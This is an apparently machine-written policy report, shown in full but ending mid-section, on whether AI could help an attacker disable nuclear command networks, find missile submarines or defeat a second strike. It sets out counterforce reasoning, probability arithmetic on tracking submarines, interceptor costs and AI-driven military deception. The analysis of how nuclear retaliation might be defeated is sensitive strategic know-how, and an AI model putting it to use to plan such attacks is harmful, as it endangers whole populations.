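# Could AI Speed Up or Enable Cyber Attacks on Nuclear Command and Submarine Communications?

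## How nuclear-armed states secure the ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that the attacker would find unacceptable. The threat is credible only if the victim could still carry it out after being attacked. Since the 1950s, nuclear-armed states have therefore put much of their effort into ensuring that some of their weapons, and the means of sending them orders, would survive a surprise attack. Nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack is called a second strike, and it is secure if no initial attack can prevent it. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of whether an initial attack could. An attacker with good enough AI might disable the systems that carry launch orders, cut off communication with the submarines that wait at sea to retaliate, or find and sink those submarines.

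A state's ability to retaliate depends less on how many weapons it owns than on how many would survive a first strike. A thousand warheads at one known airfield deter less than fifty that nobody can find, and in a crisis they may even invite attack, since a single strike would disarm the state. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a history and assessment of the American command network, traces this concern to the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union acquired missiles that could reach the United States. In 1958, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence needed forces able to survive an attack, with backups for whatever failed. The United States was moving in the same direction. It put part of its bomber fleet on alert, and its first submarines armed with nuclear missiles began patrols in 1960.

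A secure second strike also limits what a stronger state can demand of a weaker one. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who analyze AI and deterrence, explained this standard view on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear-armed rivals depend less on the balance of power than on which side will accept a higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russia regards as vital. A state that lost its second strike would also lose this protection from coercion.

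### Silos, trucks, aircraft and submarines

States protect nuclear weapons from a first strike mainly by making them hard to destroy or hard to find. Underground silos are in known locations, but concrete and steel shield the missiles, and an attacker has to aim at every silo separately. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, are hard to find because their crews move them between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting, often at night or under cloud. Submarines also hide, staying out of sight for months. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but crews can take off on warning and commanders can call them back.

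The mix differs by country. The table gives January 2026 estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The figures are less certain than they used to be because the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to exchange data on their arsenals expired in February 2026.

| State | Usable warheads (of which deployed) | On land | At sea | In the air |
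|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 (1,770) | 400 missiles in silos | 14 missile submarines | 65 nuclear-capable bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 (1,796) | Missiles in silos and on trucks | 8 Borei-class submarines and some older boats | About 60 bombers |
| China | 620 (perhaps 34) | More long-range launchers than either rival, in silos and on trucks | 6 missile submarines | Bombers gaining a nuclear role |
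| Britain | 225 (120) | None | 4 missile submarines | None of its own |

The United States spreads its nuclear forces over land, sea and air, an arrangement known as the triad, so that no single method of attack would destroy all of them. It has no mobile launchers on land, which Winter-Levy attributed to public unease about nuclear weapons on the roads. Submarines carry most of the warheads on its ballistic missiles, about 970 of roughly 1,370 by Kristensen and Korda's count.

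Russia also has a triad, with land-based missiles on trucks as well as in silos. Aircraft are exposed at their bases, and Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers there in 2025. Russia has since dispersed many of the rest among other airfields.

China long relied on a small, hidden force and stored its warheads apart from their missiles. Most of its warheads are still in storage. But according to the US Defense Department, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and keeps submarines on near-continuous patrol. It is uncertain whether those missiles carry nuclear warheads in peacetime. The table's figure of 34 deployed warheads is based partly on private remarks by American officials.

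Britain relies on submarines alone to deliver its own nuclear weapons and always keeps at least one of its four on patrol. It is also buying aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs under a NATO arrangement. Keeping one submarine at sea has been hard on crews, because delays in maintenance and in building replacements have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150 to 200 in recent years.

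Unlike submarines, silos are fixed targets that an accurate enough attacker could destroy, so a government that depends on them may plan to launch on warning. This means firing when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. A land-based missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and detection, assessment and consultation use up much of that time. Russia and the United States have long said that they must keep missiles on high alert for this reason. China appears to be developing the same option, though it maintains that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The US Defense Department reports that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

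Launch on warning carries the risk of responding to a false alarm. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and both put American forces on higher alert. Under American procedure, officials look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, before treating an attack as real. A state whose submarines could survive an attack and retaliate later has less need to launch on warning.

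### The network that carries the decision

A government cannot retaliate with its surviving weapons unless it can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn of attack, support a decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) distinguishes command and control, which is the authority a president exercises over nuclear forces, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it. American doctrine divides the work of NC3 into five functions.

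Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about a state's own forces, other states' forces and possible attacks. US satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of lift-off, and large radars in North America, Greenland and Britain then track it in flight. Other sensors detect nuclear explosions.

Planning means preparing and revising options for using nuclear weapons, mostly long before anyone needs them. It depends on staff, intelligence and databases of possible targets. The United States first combined this work in 1960 under a joint Air Force and Navy staff, which produced a single national war plan within the year.

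Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation that lead up to an order. The main hub is a command centre in the Pentagon, with bunkers elsewhere as backups. If the centres on the ground were destroyed, a president or defence secretary could direct forces from a small fleet of converted Boeing 747s.

Force direction means carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop. Orders go out as short encrypted messages, which crews must authenticate before they act. The messages travel simultaneously over land lines, radio, satellites hardened against jamming and nuclear effects, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

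Force management, the assignment, training and maintenance of nuclear forces, is the routine work that keeps them fit to respond.

The effect of an attack on this network would depend on which function it hit. If an attacker disabled the warning sensors, the victim might lose the chance to launch its silo-based missiles in time. But it would still have its submarines, and it would know without satellites that nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. To prevent the surviving forces from retaliating, the attacker would have to stop everyone with authority from reaching a decision, or block every route for sending the order. Planning and force management take place over months and years, so disrupting them would weaken a force slowly and leave time for repair.

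Nobody outside government can say exactly how many systems the American network contains. Lalwani put the number at more than 150. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite estimates of more than 200, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components. The figures probably differ because each author separates systems differently. A satellite constellation and its ground terminals, for example, can count as one item or several. The network also lacks a clear boundary because most of its systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. An attacker in a conventional war could therefore damage nuclear command without meaning to.

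Much of the network dates from the Cold War, and the United States is replacing a good part of it: the warning satellites, the hardened communications satellites, the airborne command posts and the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034. The new digital equipment replaces equipment that was often analogue, and Hays regards this change as both an opportunity and a source of new weaknesses.

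The American network is the best documented, but findings about it do not necessarily apply to other countries' networks. Russia's is similar in age and scale. China's is simpler and newer, according to Saltini and colleagues, so China does not have to fit modern equipment to Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan have few command centres and keep them close to the political leadership, which raises the concern that a single attack could do disproportionate damage.

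Nuclear command networks must meet two conflicting demands, which Americans call the "always/never" rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders it, and must never work otherwise. Letting many officers launch on their own judgement would be the simplest way to guarantee retaliation, but it would also make an unauthorised launch much more likely. States have settled on different compromises. The United States requires codes and authentication, but classified procedures allow a senior officer aboard an airborne command post to direct nuclear operations if the centres on the ground are lost. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens on concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to set off retaliation if an attack had wiped out the leadership. With arrangements like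 these, cutting off a capital's communications does not by itself stop the country's nuclear forces from retaliating.

### Why submarines matter most

A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. Most analysts consider it the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours three reasons. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and nearly every other form of electromagnetic detection, so searchers depend mainly on sound. Engineers also design the boats to be so quiet that nuclear-powered submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew detected the other.

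A single surviving submarine could also do enormous damage. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, which is on the high side for the American fleet today. An American submarine carries up to 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average of four or five warheads on each, or 80 to 100 in total. Even 80 warheads are enough to destroy the main cities of any country, so an attacker who missed one submarine would have failed.

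The water that hides a submarine from radar also stops most radio signals, and a crew that transmits, or comes close to the surface to receive, makes the submarine easier to find. Crews on patrol therefore receive far more than they transmit, and navies maintain special low-frequency links, some of them carried by aircraft, to reach them at depth. The people directing the force may have no quick way of knowing whether a submarine has received an order, or whether it is still there. A navy can trade the risk of losing contact against the risk of detection by changing how its submarines operate, but it cannot eliminate both. Threats to submarine communications and concealment are therefore partly the same problem, since a navy might have to accept more exposure if contact became less dependable, or less contact if exposure became more dangerous.

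### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy divide the ways of defeating a second strike into three: destroy the weapons, block the order, or intercept the missiles.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them, rather than cities. An attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate at all is called a disarming first strike, or a splendid first strike. The attacker would have to find every silo, missile truck, bomber and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same moment. A more modest goal is damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation without expecting to prevent all of it.

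Blocking the order to retaliate would leave the weapons intact but unused. To do this, the attacker would try to disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) through physical attack, cyber operations or both, for long enough that no valid order reached the surviving forces.

Interception happens after the other side has fired its missiles. A defence against a large attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at about twenty times the speed of sound and tell the real warheads from decoys. Decoys are usually far cheaper than the interceptors used against them.

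The three can also work together. A counterforce strike that destroyed most of an arsenal would leave fewer missiles to intercept, and a delay in the launch order would give the attacker more time to hunt for surviving weapons. An attack on command links could therefore help an attacker even if it blocked orders for only a few hours. This report covers how AI might affect the blocking of launch orders and the submarine part of counterforce. Mobile launchers and missile defence matter here mainly because a state could still retaliate if it kept its mobile launchers or could still get missiles through.

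### What would count as a material difference

Claims that AI will make such attacks "easier" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

AI might make an existing kind of attack cheaper or faster. An intelligence service that already searches foreign networks for weaknesses might need fewer people to do it, or a navy that already analyses underwater recordings might finish in hours instead of weeks. This effect is the easiest to demonstrate, but it is the weakest basis for a conclusion about deterrence, because a state could halve the cost of an operation that still had no chance of preventing retaliation.

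AI might let an attacker do something that no amount of money or staff would have made possible before, such as following a quiet submarine across the open ocean for weeks. Such a capability would change military planning at once, because the defender would have to respond to it even if it worked only some of the time.

AI might also make an attack reliable enough for a leader to act on. This is by far the most demanding standard. Suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea and that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the attacker would probably face retaliation from at least one submarine. To raise the chance of complete success to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

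That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one new sensor either exposed every submarine or exposed none, the chance of complete success could be close to the chance that the sensor worked. But the attacker would be risking the country on one untried technology, and the leader would have to trust the estimate as well as the weapon. Lalwani asked what a president would do on hearing that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, suggesting that he might well doubt it.

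An ability can meet one of these standards without meeting another. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy describes this as a real new ability that never came close to supporting a disarming strike.

How much reliability a leader would demand also depends on the alternative to striking. In peacetime, even a small chance of losing several cities is a strong reason to hold back. A leader who believed that the other side was about to launch anyway might accept much worse odds, because the alternative would be a full attack. An ability too unreliable for a disarming first strike could therefore still be good enough for damage limitation in a crisis.

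## The case that a large lead in AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable

Most strategists treat a disarming first strike as close to impossible. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, who researches AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost rather than physics has kept attackers from finding submarines, tracking missile trucks and intercepting any missiles that survive. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the research, design and engineering behind military hardware. A country well ahead in AI could then afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on the scale it needed, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

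Pimpale calls the result nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to strike first without suffering retaliation. A country with nuclear primacy might never need to strike, since it could win most serious disputes by threat alone.

### Accuracy and sensors before AI

The claim that technology is eroding second-strike capability predates the current interest in AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy over Russia and China. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.) They cited improvements in American weapons, the decay of Russia's forces since the Soviet collapse, and China's slow modernisation, but not AI. Safranchuk (2006) reported in *Beyond MAD* that Russian commentators thought the thesis illogical and irresponsible.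 Pimpale, who draws on *The End of MAD?*, thinks some of its assumptions were optimistic.

Eleven years later, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press made a broader claim that did not depend on the state of Russia's forces in one decade. They argued that accurate missiles had made hardened silos less safe, that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and that arms cuts since the Cold War had left an attacker fewer weapons to destroy.

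The best evidence for this case concerns silos. The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent today. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and would leave about 20 now, which is far fewer but still enough for a terrible retaliation.

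The evidence on submarines is thinner. Lieber and Press point out that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and infer that no hiding place stays safe forever. Snyder and Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for extending its conclusion to American missile submarines. Lieber and Press had themselves expected the strongest countries to keep survivable forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so. Their brief mentions AI only as one of several advances, along with cyber operations and missile defence, that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing. The newer argument gives AI a much larger role, because a big enough lead might leave even one of the strongest countries struggling to keep its forces survivable against another.

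### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's case rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. He illustrates it with missile defence. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, and the rival can always restore its deterrent by building a few more. If interceptors cost only $100,000, the defender spends $0.10 for every $1, and its rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

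In this example, the country buying interceptors is planning to strike first, and it needs them to stop the missiles that survive its attack.

The table starts from Pimpale's prices and adds two cases that he does not work through.

| Case | Price of a missile | Price of an interceptor | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Interceptors become 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
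| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| Both become 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 |

Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, since much of the price of aerospace equipment pays for engineering and paperwork. With his starting prices, a tenfold cut only brings the two sides level, and his example of a reversed ratio needs a hundredfold cut. The last row matters more, because the ratio does not change if both countries have the same AI and it helps them equally. The argument therefore depends on a gap between them, not on AI progress alone.

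Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives more realistic prices. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its whole territory, at about $70 million each. Pimpale thinks AI and better manufacturing could cut the price of each to about $3 million. He also proposes a layer of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. The idea dates from Brilliant Pebbles, an American programme of the 1980s, and the current Golden Dome project has revived it. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion, which is small compared with an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year.

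Despite the low total, stopping more missiles would be expensive, because at any moment most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth, and each can be used only once. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten fired from the same place takes all 100,000. On those figures, the defender would have to spend another $2 billion for every extra missile that a rival can fire from one place, far more than the missile costs to build. The estimate also assumes that the price of reaching orbit falls to $100 a kilogram. At the $1,600 that he gives as today's price, the launches alone would cost $160 billion.

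Pimpale's own numbers do not reverse the ratio for the orbital layer. He would reply that they do not have to, because he wants the interceptors only for the few missiles left after a first strike. He concedes that defence against an intact arsenal will probably remain implausible. Cheaper ground-based interceptors would supplement the orbital ones, and a rival that bunched its submarines together to overwhelm the defence would make them easier to find. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the case for missile defence depend on how well the rest of the attack has gone.

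### Progress too fast for the defender

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on how quickly a technology arrives than on its price. Long-range missiles, missiles with several warheads and thermonuclear weapons all strained deterrence, but each arrived gradually enough for rivals to adapt. The essay asks what would have happened if the United States had possessed a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Washington would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more diverse, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack first.

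AI might cause that sort of jump. The essay predicts that an American government with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would use it to automate military research and get years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. A rival that once had a decade to respond might have only a year or two.

Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion by comparing construction times. New submarines take longer to build than satellites, so a defender could be vulnerable for a time because the attacker's sensors had improved faster than its submarines. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready in two to five years. In the meantime, a defender could build more silos, submarines and missile trucks. He expects this to work at first, but doubts that it would work for long against a rival that had lower costs and could answer each countermeasure faster. A treaty might help,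 but the leading country would have little reason to sign one without large concessions.

Both the essay and Pimpale give evidence against the idea that a country leading in AI could make a rival's nuclear forces vulnerable before the rival had time to respond. The essay points out that even the US government's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years, which is long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project. Pimpale accepts that a country could use covers and decoys to hide its missile trucks again within months. He also accepts that large interceptor constellations would be impossible to disguise, so a rival would see one being built even if AI had designed it in weeks.

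The history of the 1950s also supports the essay's argument less than its thought experiment suggests. By Pimpale's account, the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in that decade, but its leaders recoiled from the number of people a strike would kill. He therefore treats reluctance to use nuclear weapons as a separate barrier, which he thinks technology could lower. More accurate weapons could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate covers only a strike that goes as planned, and a leader would also have to consider the cities at home that a missed submarine could destroy.

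### How partial successes could add up

Neither author expects any single technology to defeat a second strike. Their case is that several incomplete abilities could be enough together.

They expect attacks on nuclear command to help an attacker mainly by causing delay. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack warning systems outright. He cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved able to find software vulnerabilities, as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse the people who rely on those systems, slow them down or make them doubt what they see. In the longer essay, he says that attacks on communications are unlikely to remove a prepared country's ability to retaliate. Similarly, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that American command has so many human and technical backups that even a very large attack would not prevent an order from getting out. It describes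 the likely result as a disruption of minutes or hours, which would give the attacker more time to look for surviving weapons.

Better sensors would shorten that search. Pimpale argues that satellites and underwater drones together could expose submarines that no single method can follow, though he concedes that several of the methods face hard physical limits. He also accepts that, as some experts expect, new technology may help submarines hide more than it helps others find them. But he argues that a large lead in AI could give one side the benefits many years before the other. The essay, for its part, gives counterforce alone low odds of success, partly because camouflage and decoys are cheap.

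Only missile defence can make up for failures in the other parts of the attack. If it can stop twenty missiles, the attack can succeed even if the attacker misses a submarine carrying that many.

With missile defence, an attacker would not have to find every submarine, but the defence would have to be nearly perfect, though a government prepared to lose a city or two could manage with less. In the earlier example of ten submarines at sea, each with a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, one survives on average. If it is American, it carries up to 20 missiles and perhaps 80 to 100 warheads. Each of today's American interceptors has about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to about 96 per cent, if their failures are independent, but at that rate 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 warheads. A future defence might hit the missiles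 before they release their warheads, but to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 20, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one.

The essay also estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying one North Korean missile of a recent type, and many times that number for a faster modern one. It adds that nuclear weapons can be delivered by means other than missiles. Even so, according to the essay, a first strike could plausibly destroy enough of an arsenal for defences to stop the rest.

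One part of an attack can also undermine another. Pimpale warns that a defender that discovered an intrusion into its command network might raise its alert level, sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its missile trucks. A cyber operation meant to gain time would then make these forces harder to find. Preparations for an attack would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and any leak could have the same effect. Pimpale regards this coordination problem, which better hardware does not solve, as the largest uncertainty in the early stages of a strike.

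An attacker must also account for the weapons of its target's allies. China could not safely disarm only the United States, because Britain and France might retaliate on America's behalf. Pimpale mentions this but largely sets it aside for reasons of space, although it could mean carrying out three very difficult operations instead of one.

### How large a lead the argument needs

Pimpale does not say how large a lead would be needed. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026, says it could easily reverse, and acknowledges that some of the technologies he discusses would need a much larger one. For 2032 to 2038, he assumes AI that works like tireless digital colleagues and can do almost all low-skilled office work, most programming and a good deal of engineering. He does not assume superintelligence. AI may reach this level in programming sooner, since the best models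 of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The assumption that AI will speed up manufacturing to match is harder to defend. Pimpale calls this an open question because much manufacturing knowledge has never been written down.

The LessWrong essay assumes far more capable AI and a far larger lead, yet its conclusion about whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent is more modest: "Probably not". China has its own AI industry, so it could keep improving its forces and leave Washington unsure of success. Russia has almost no AI industry, and the essay expects that any time its arsenal gained would do it little good. The United States might never need to attack, since Russia could fall so far behind economically that it gave way under pressure or collapsed politically. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or coerce. In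 the comments, the essay's author adds that the lead required depends on how much damage the attacker will tolerate, so a government that cared little about its own civilians could act with a smaller lead.

Other writers hold the general view without working out the military details. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same strategy to a general audience, places the danger at the point where one country is about to build AI that improves itself. On this view, the outcome depends on who gets there first, even if the margin is small at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly been influential in Washington, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".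 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that this view assumes economic and technological superiority will turn into military superiority. They doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination of the losers.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that the first country to automate AI research might quickly turn a small lead into a large one, because each improvement would speed up the next. He stresses that a one-week lead would not be decisive if the other side stayed nearly as capable. He also lists nuclear weapons among the strongest reasons to doubt that even superintelligence would bring dominance, since an attempt to disable a rival's arsenal could easily leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

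## The case that nuclear retaliation will stay secure

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy agree with Pimpale that AI could help an attacker with nearly every part of a disarming first strike. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), their essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, they accept that AI could speed up the search for missile trucks and submarines, strengthen cyber operations and improve missile defences. They still expect deterrence to hold, because all these improvements would have to work together on the first attempt, against a government trying to defeat them. Edward Geist, who studies nuclear strategy and AI at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adds that AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side searching for them.

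### Every weapon at once

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find every missile submarine. Suppose eight are at sea and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of tracking each one, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all eight is 0.95^8, or about 0.66. To raise that to 0.95, the attacker needs a chance of 0.95^(1/8), or about 0.994, for each submarine. That means failing to track only about one submarine in 160, instead of one in 20.

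| Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all eight | Chance of missing no more than one | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 0.08 |
| 0.994 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The eight results would probably not be independent, because the attacker would use much the same sensors and software against every submarine. If the chance of tracking each submarine stays at 0.95, the chance of tracking all eight could be anywhere from 0.60, when no two submarines ever escape together, to 0.95, when either all of them escape or none does. A more realistic case combines shared and separate failures. Suppose the system has a 0.96 chance of working and, when it works, a 0.99 chance of tracking each submarine independently. The chance of tracking each submarine is still about 0.95, but the chance of tracking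 all eight rises to about 0.89.

Correlation also makes failure worse for the attacker. If the results are perfectly correlated, there is a 5 per cent chance that all eight submarines escape and the attacker faces the whole fleet, compared with practically no chance if the results are independent. An attacker that saw no submarines would presumably call off the strike, but one that was following eight decoys might not know that anything was wrong.

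An attacker would have to deal with more than submarines. If it had a 0.95 chance of dealing with all the submarines, and the same chance with all the trucks, all the silos and the command network, it would have about a 0.81 chance of succeeding at all four, again assuming independence. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so better searching would not help an attacker destroy them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that finding the deepest bunkers is not the difficulty.

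Large and varied forces benefit much more from this arithmetic than small ones do. Britain may have only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 0.95 chance of tracking it has the same chance of tracking Britain's entire nuclear force at sea. Britain's protection would then depend more on the prospect of American retaliation.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker would also need good evidence that its chances were as high as it believed. Even with no failures, it would need about 500 trials to be 95 per cent confident that its true chance of tracking a submarine was at least 0.994.

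An attacker can practise parts of an attack on a rival's nuclear forces, but not the combined attack on the real targets. Navies can follow foreign submarines in peacetime, as the US Navy did during the Cold War, and intelligence analysts can practise looking for missile trucks every day. But a navy that follows five submarines may not know whether it missed a sixth, and peacetime trials give little evidence of what a rival would do in a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that an attacker would have to rehearse thousands of steps, with little room for error, while avoiding anything that might provoke the rival into firing first. An attacker also cannot safely test cyber weapons on a rival's nuclear command network.

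They also expect armed forces to absorb new technology slowly. Militaries have to test it, rewrite doctrine and reorganise the units that will use it, which usually takes much longer than the technical advance. Winter-Levy thinks this delay would remain even if AI improved within weeks, though he calls the length of the delay unknowable.

### Cheap ways to stay hidden

The strongest case for AI as a search tool is in finding missile trucks, and Winter-Levy presents that case fairly. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Pictures of China's launchers are easy to get because China parades them through Beijing. AI trained on this material could shrink the area an attacker had to search, perhaps by orders of magnitude. The attacker would also need fewer nuclear warheads, since most public studies assume that it would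 bombard the whole area where a truck might be.

The defender has simple ways to enlarge that area again, such as making the trucks faster. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour after its last sighting could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, or about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 2,830 square kilometres, so a 50 per cent increase in speed more than doubles it. The real area is smaller in both cases because trucks mostly keep to roads. A defender can also hang netting over roads, have crews transmit less, or build decoys. If each launcher had four decoys that an attacker could not tell from the real launcher, the attacker would have five times as many targets.

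These methods matter to the dispute because they do not require advanced AI, and netting is cheap for everyone. Pimpale and Lalwani disagree mainly about what happens after a defender adopts these methods. Lalwani expects a cycle of measures and countermeasures that leaves the attacker uncertain, while Pimpale doubts that a country far behind in AI could keep up.

There are fewer cheap countermeasures at sea. Winter-Levy says that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, and that Russia and China can protect submarines that stay near their own coasts. But netting and decoy trucks do not help the United States, which has no mobile launchers on land. He and Lalwani accept that technology that made submarines easy to find would especially worry the United States, which keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does.

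Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. That is 175 times Pimpale's estimate for his orbiting interceptors, which assumes much cheaper manufacturing and launches. A rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles, and a desperate government might smuggle a nuclear device into enemy territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe a more extreme option, in which a weaker state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which might damage the world's climate without any missile being fired.

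Governments do not automatically adapt to new threats. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. He thinks survivable nuclear forces are too high a priority for a major power to neglect for long. But a government can respond only to a threat it knows about, and rivals might not notice if American computers got better at analysing existing data.

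### AI as a tool for deception

Decoys and false signals are old techniques, and Geist thinks AI will make them much better. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that armed forces could use machine learning to imitate the signals that sensors pick up from a missile launcher or another important target. In the method they describe, one program produces fakes, another tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. This method became well known for producing realistic pictures of people who do not exist.

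Geist and Blumenthal also describe a way to hide without imitating anything. A defender could combine decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment so that the evidence makes no sense to people or computers. They call an automated planner for such operations a "fog of war machine".

The hider's main advantage is that it knows where its own forces are and what signals they give off, so it can test a deception against an accurate model before using it. The searcher has to build its model from incomplete data, some of it planted. This advantage should hold even if the searcher has much better AI, because greater intelligence does not by itself supply the missing facts. Progress in AI is more likely to weaken Geist and Blumenthal's doubts about the software that combines data from many sensors, since they wrote in 2019 and based those doubts partly on the limits of AI at the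 time.

The size of the advantage depends on what the searcher already knows. Geist and Blumenthal expect defenders to hide real examples of their equipment and mix fakes into their genuine signals. But governments do not always hide their equipment, as China's parades show, and an intelligence service with decades of recordings would be harder to fool than one starting from nothing. Deception is also hard to rely on, because a government may wrongly trust its decoys. Commanders have often avoided deception because it takes resources from other tasks and can leave them worse off if the enemy sees through it.

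Deception could also help an attacker conceal preparations for a first strike, and Geist and Blumenthal do not claim that it always favours the defender. They predict that neither side will be able to judge who has the advantage. That uncertainty should discourage a planned disarming strike, which depends on confidence, but they also expect it to make governments more nervous in general.

### Whether the search is too hard for any computer

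Geist makes a more ambitious claim in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Lin's 2025 review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Geist has two independent reasons for doubting that computers can ever provide a complete picture of a battlefield.

One reason to expect nuclear retaliation to stay secure is that information is unreliable. Sensors fail and enemies plant false reports, so an analyst needs a way to decide which reports to discount. The analyst cannot get this from the reports themselves, even by collecting more of them, because any report that seemed to settle the matter might also be false.

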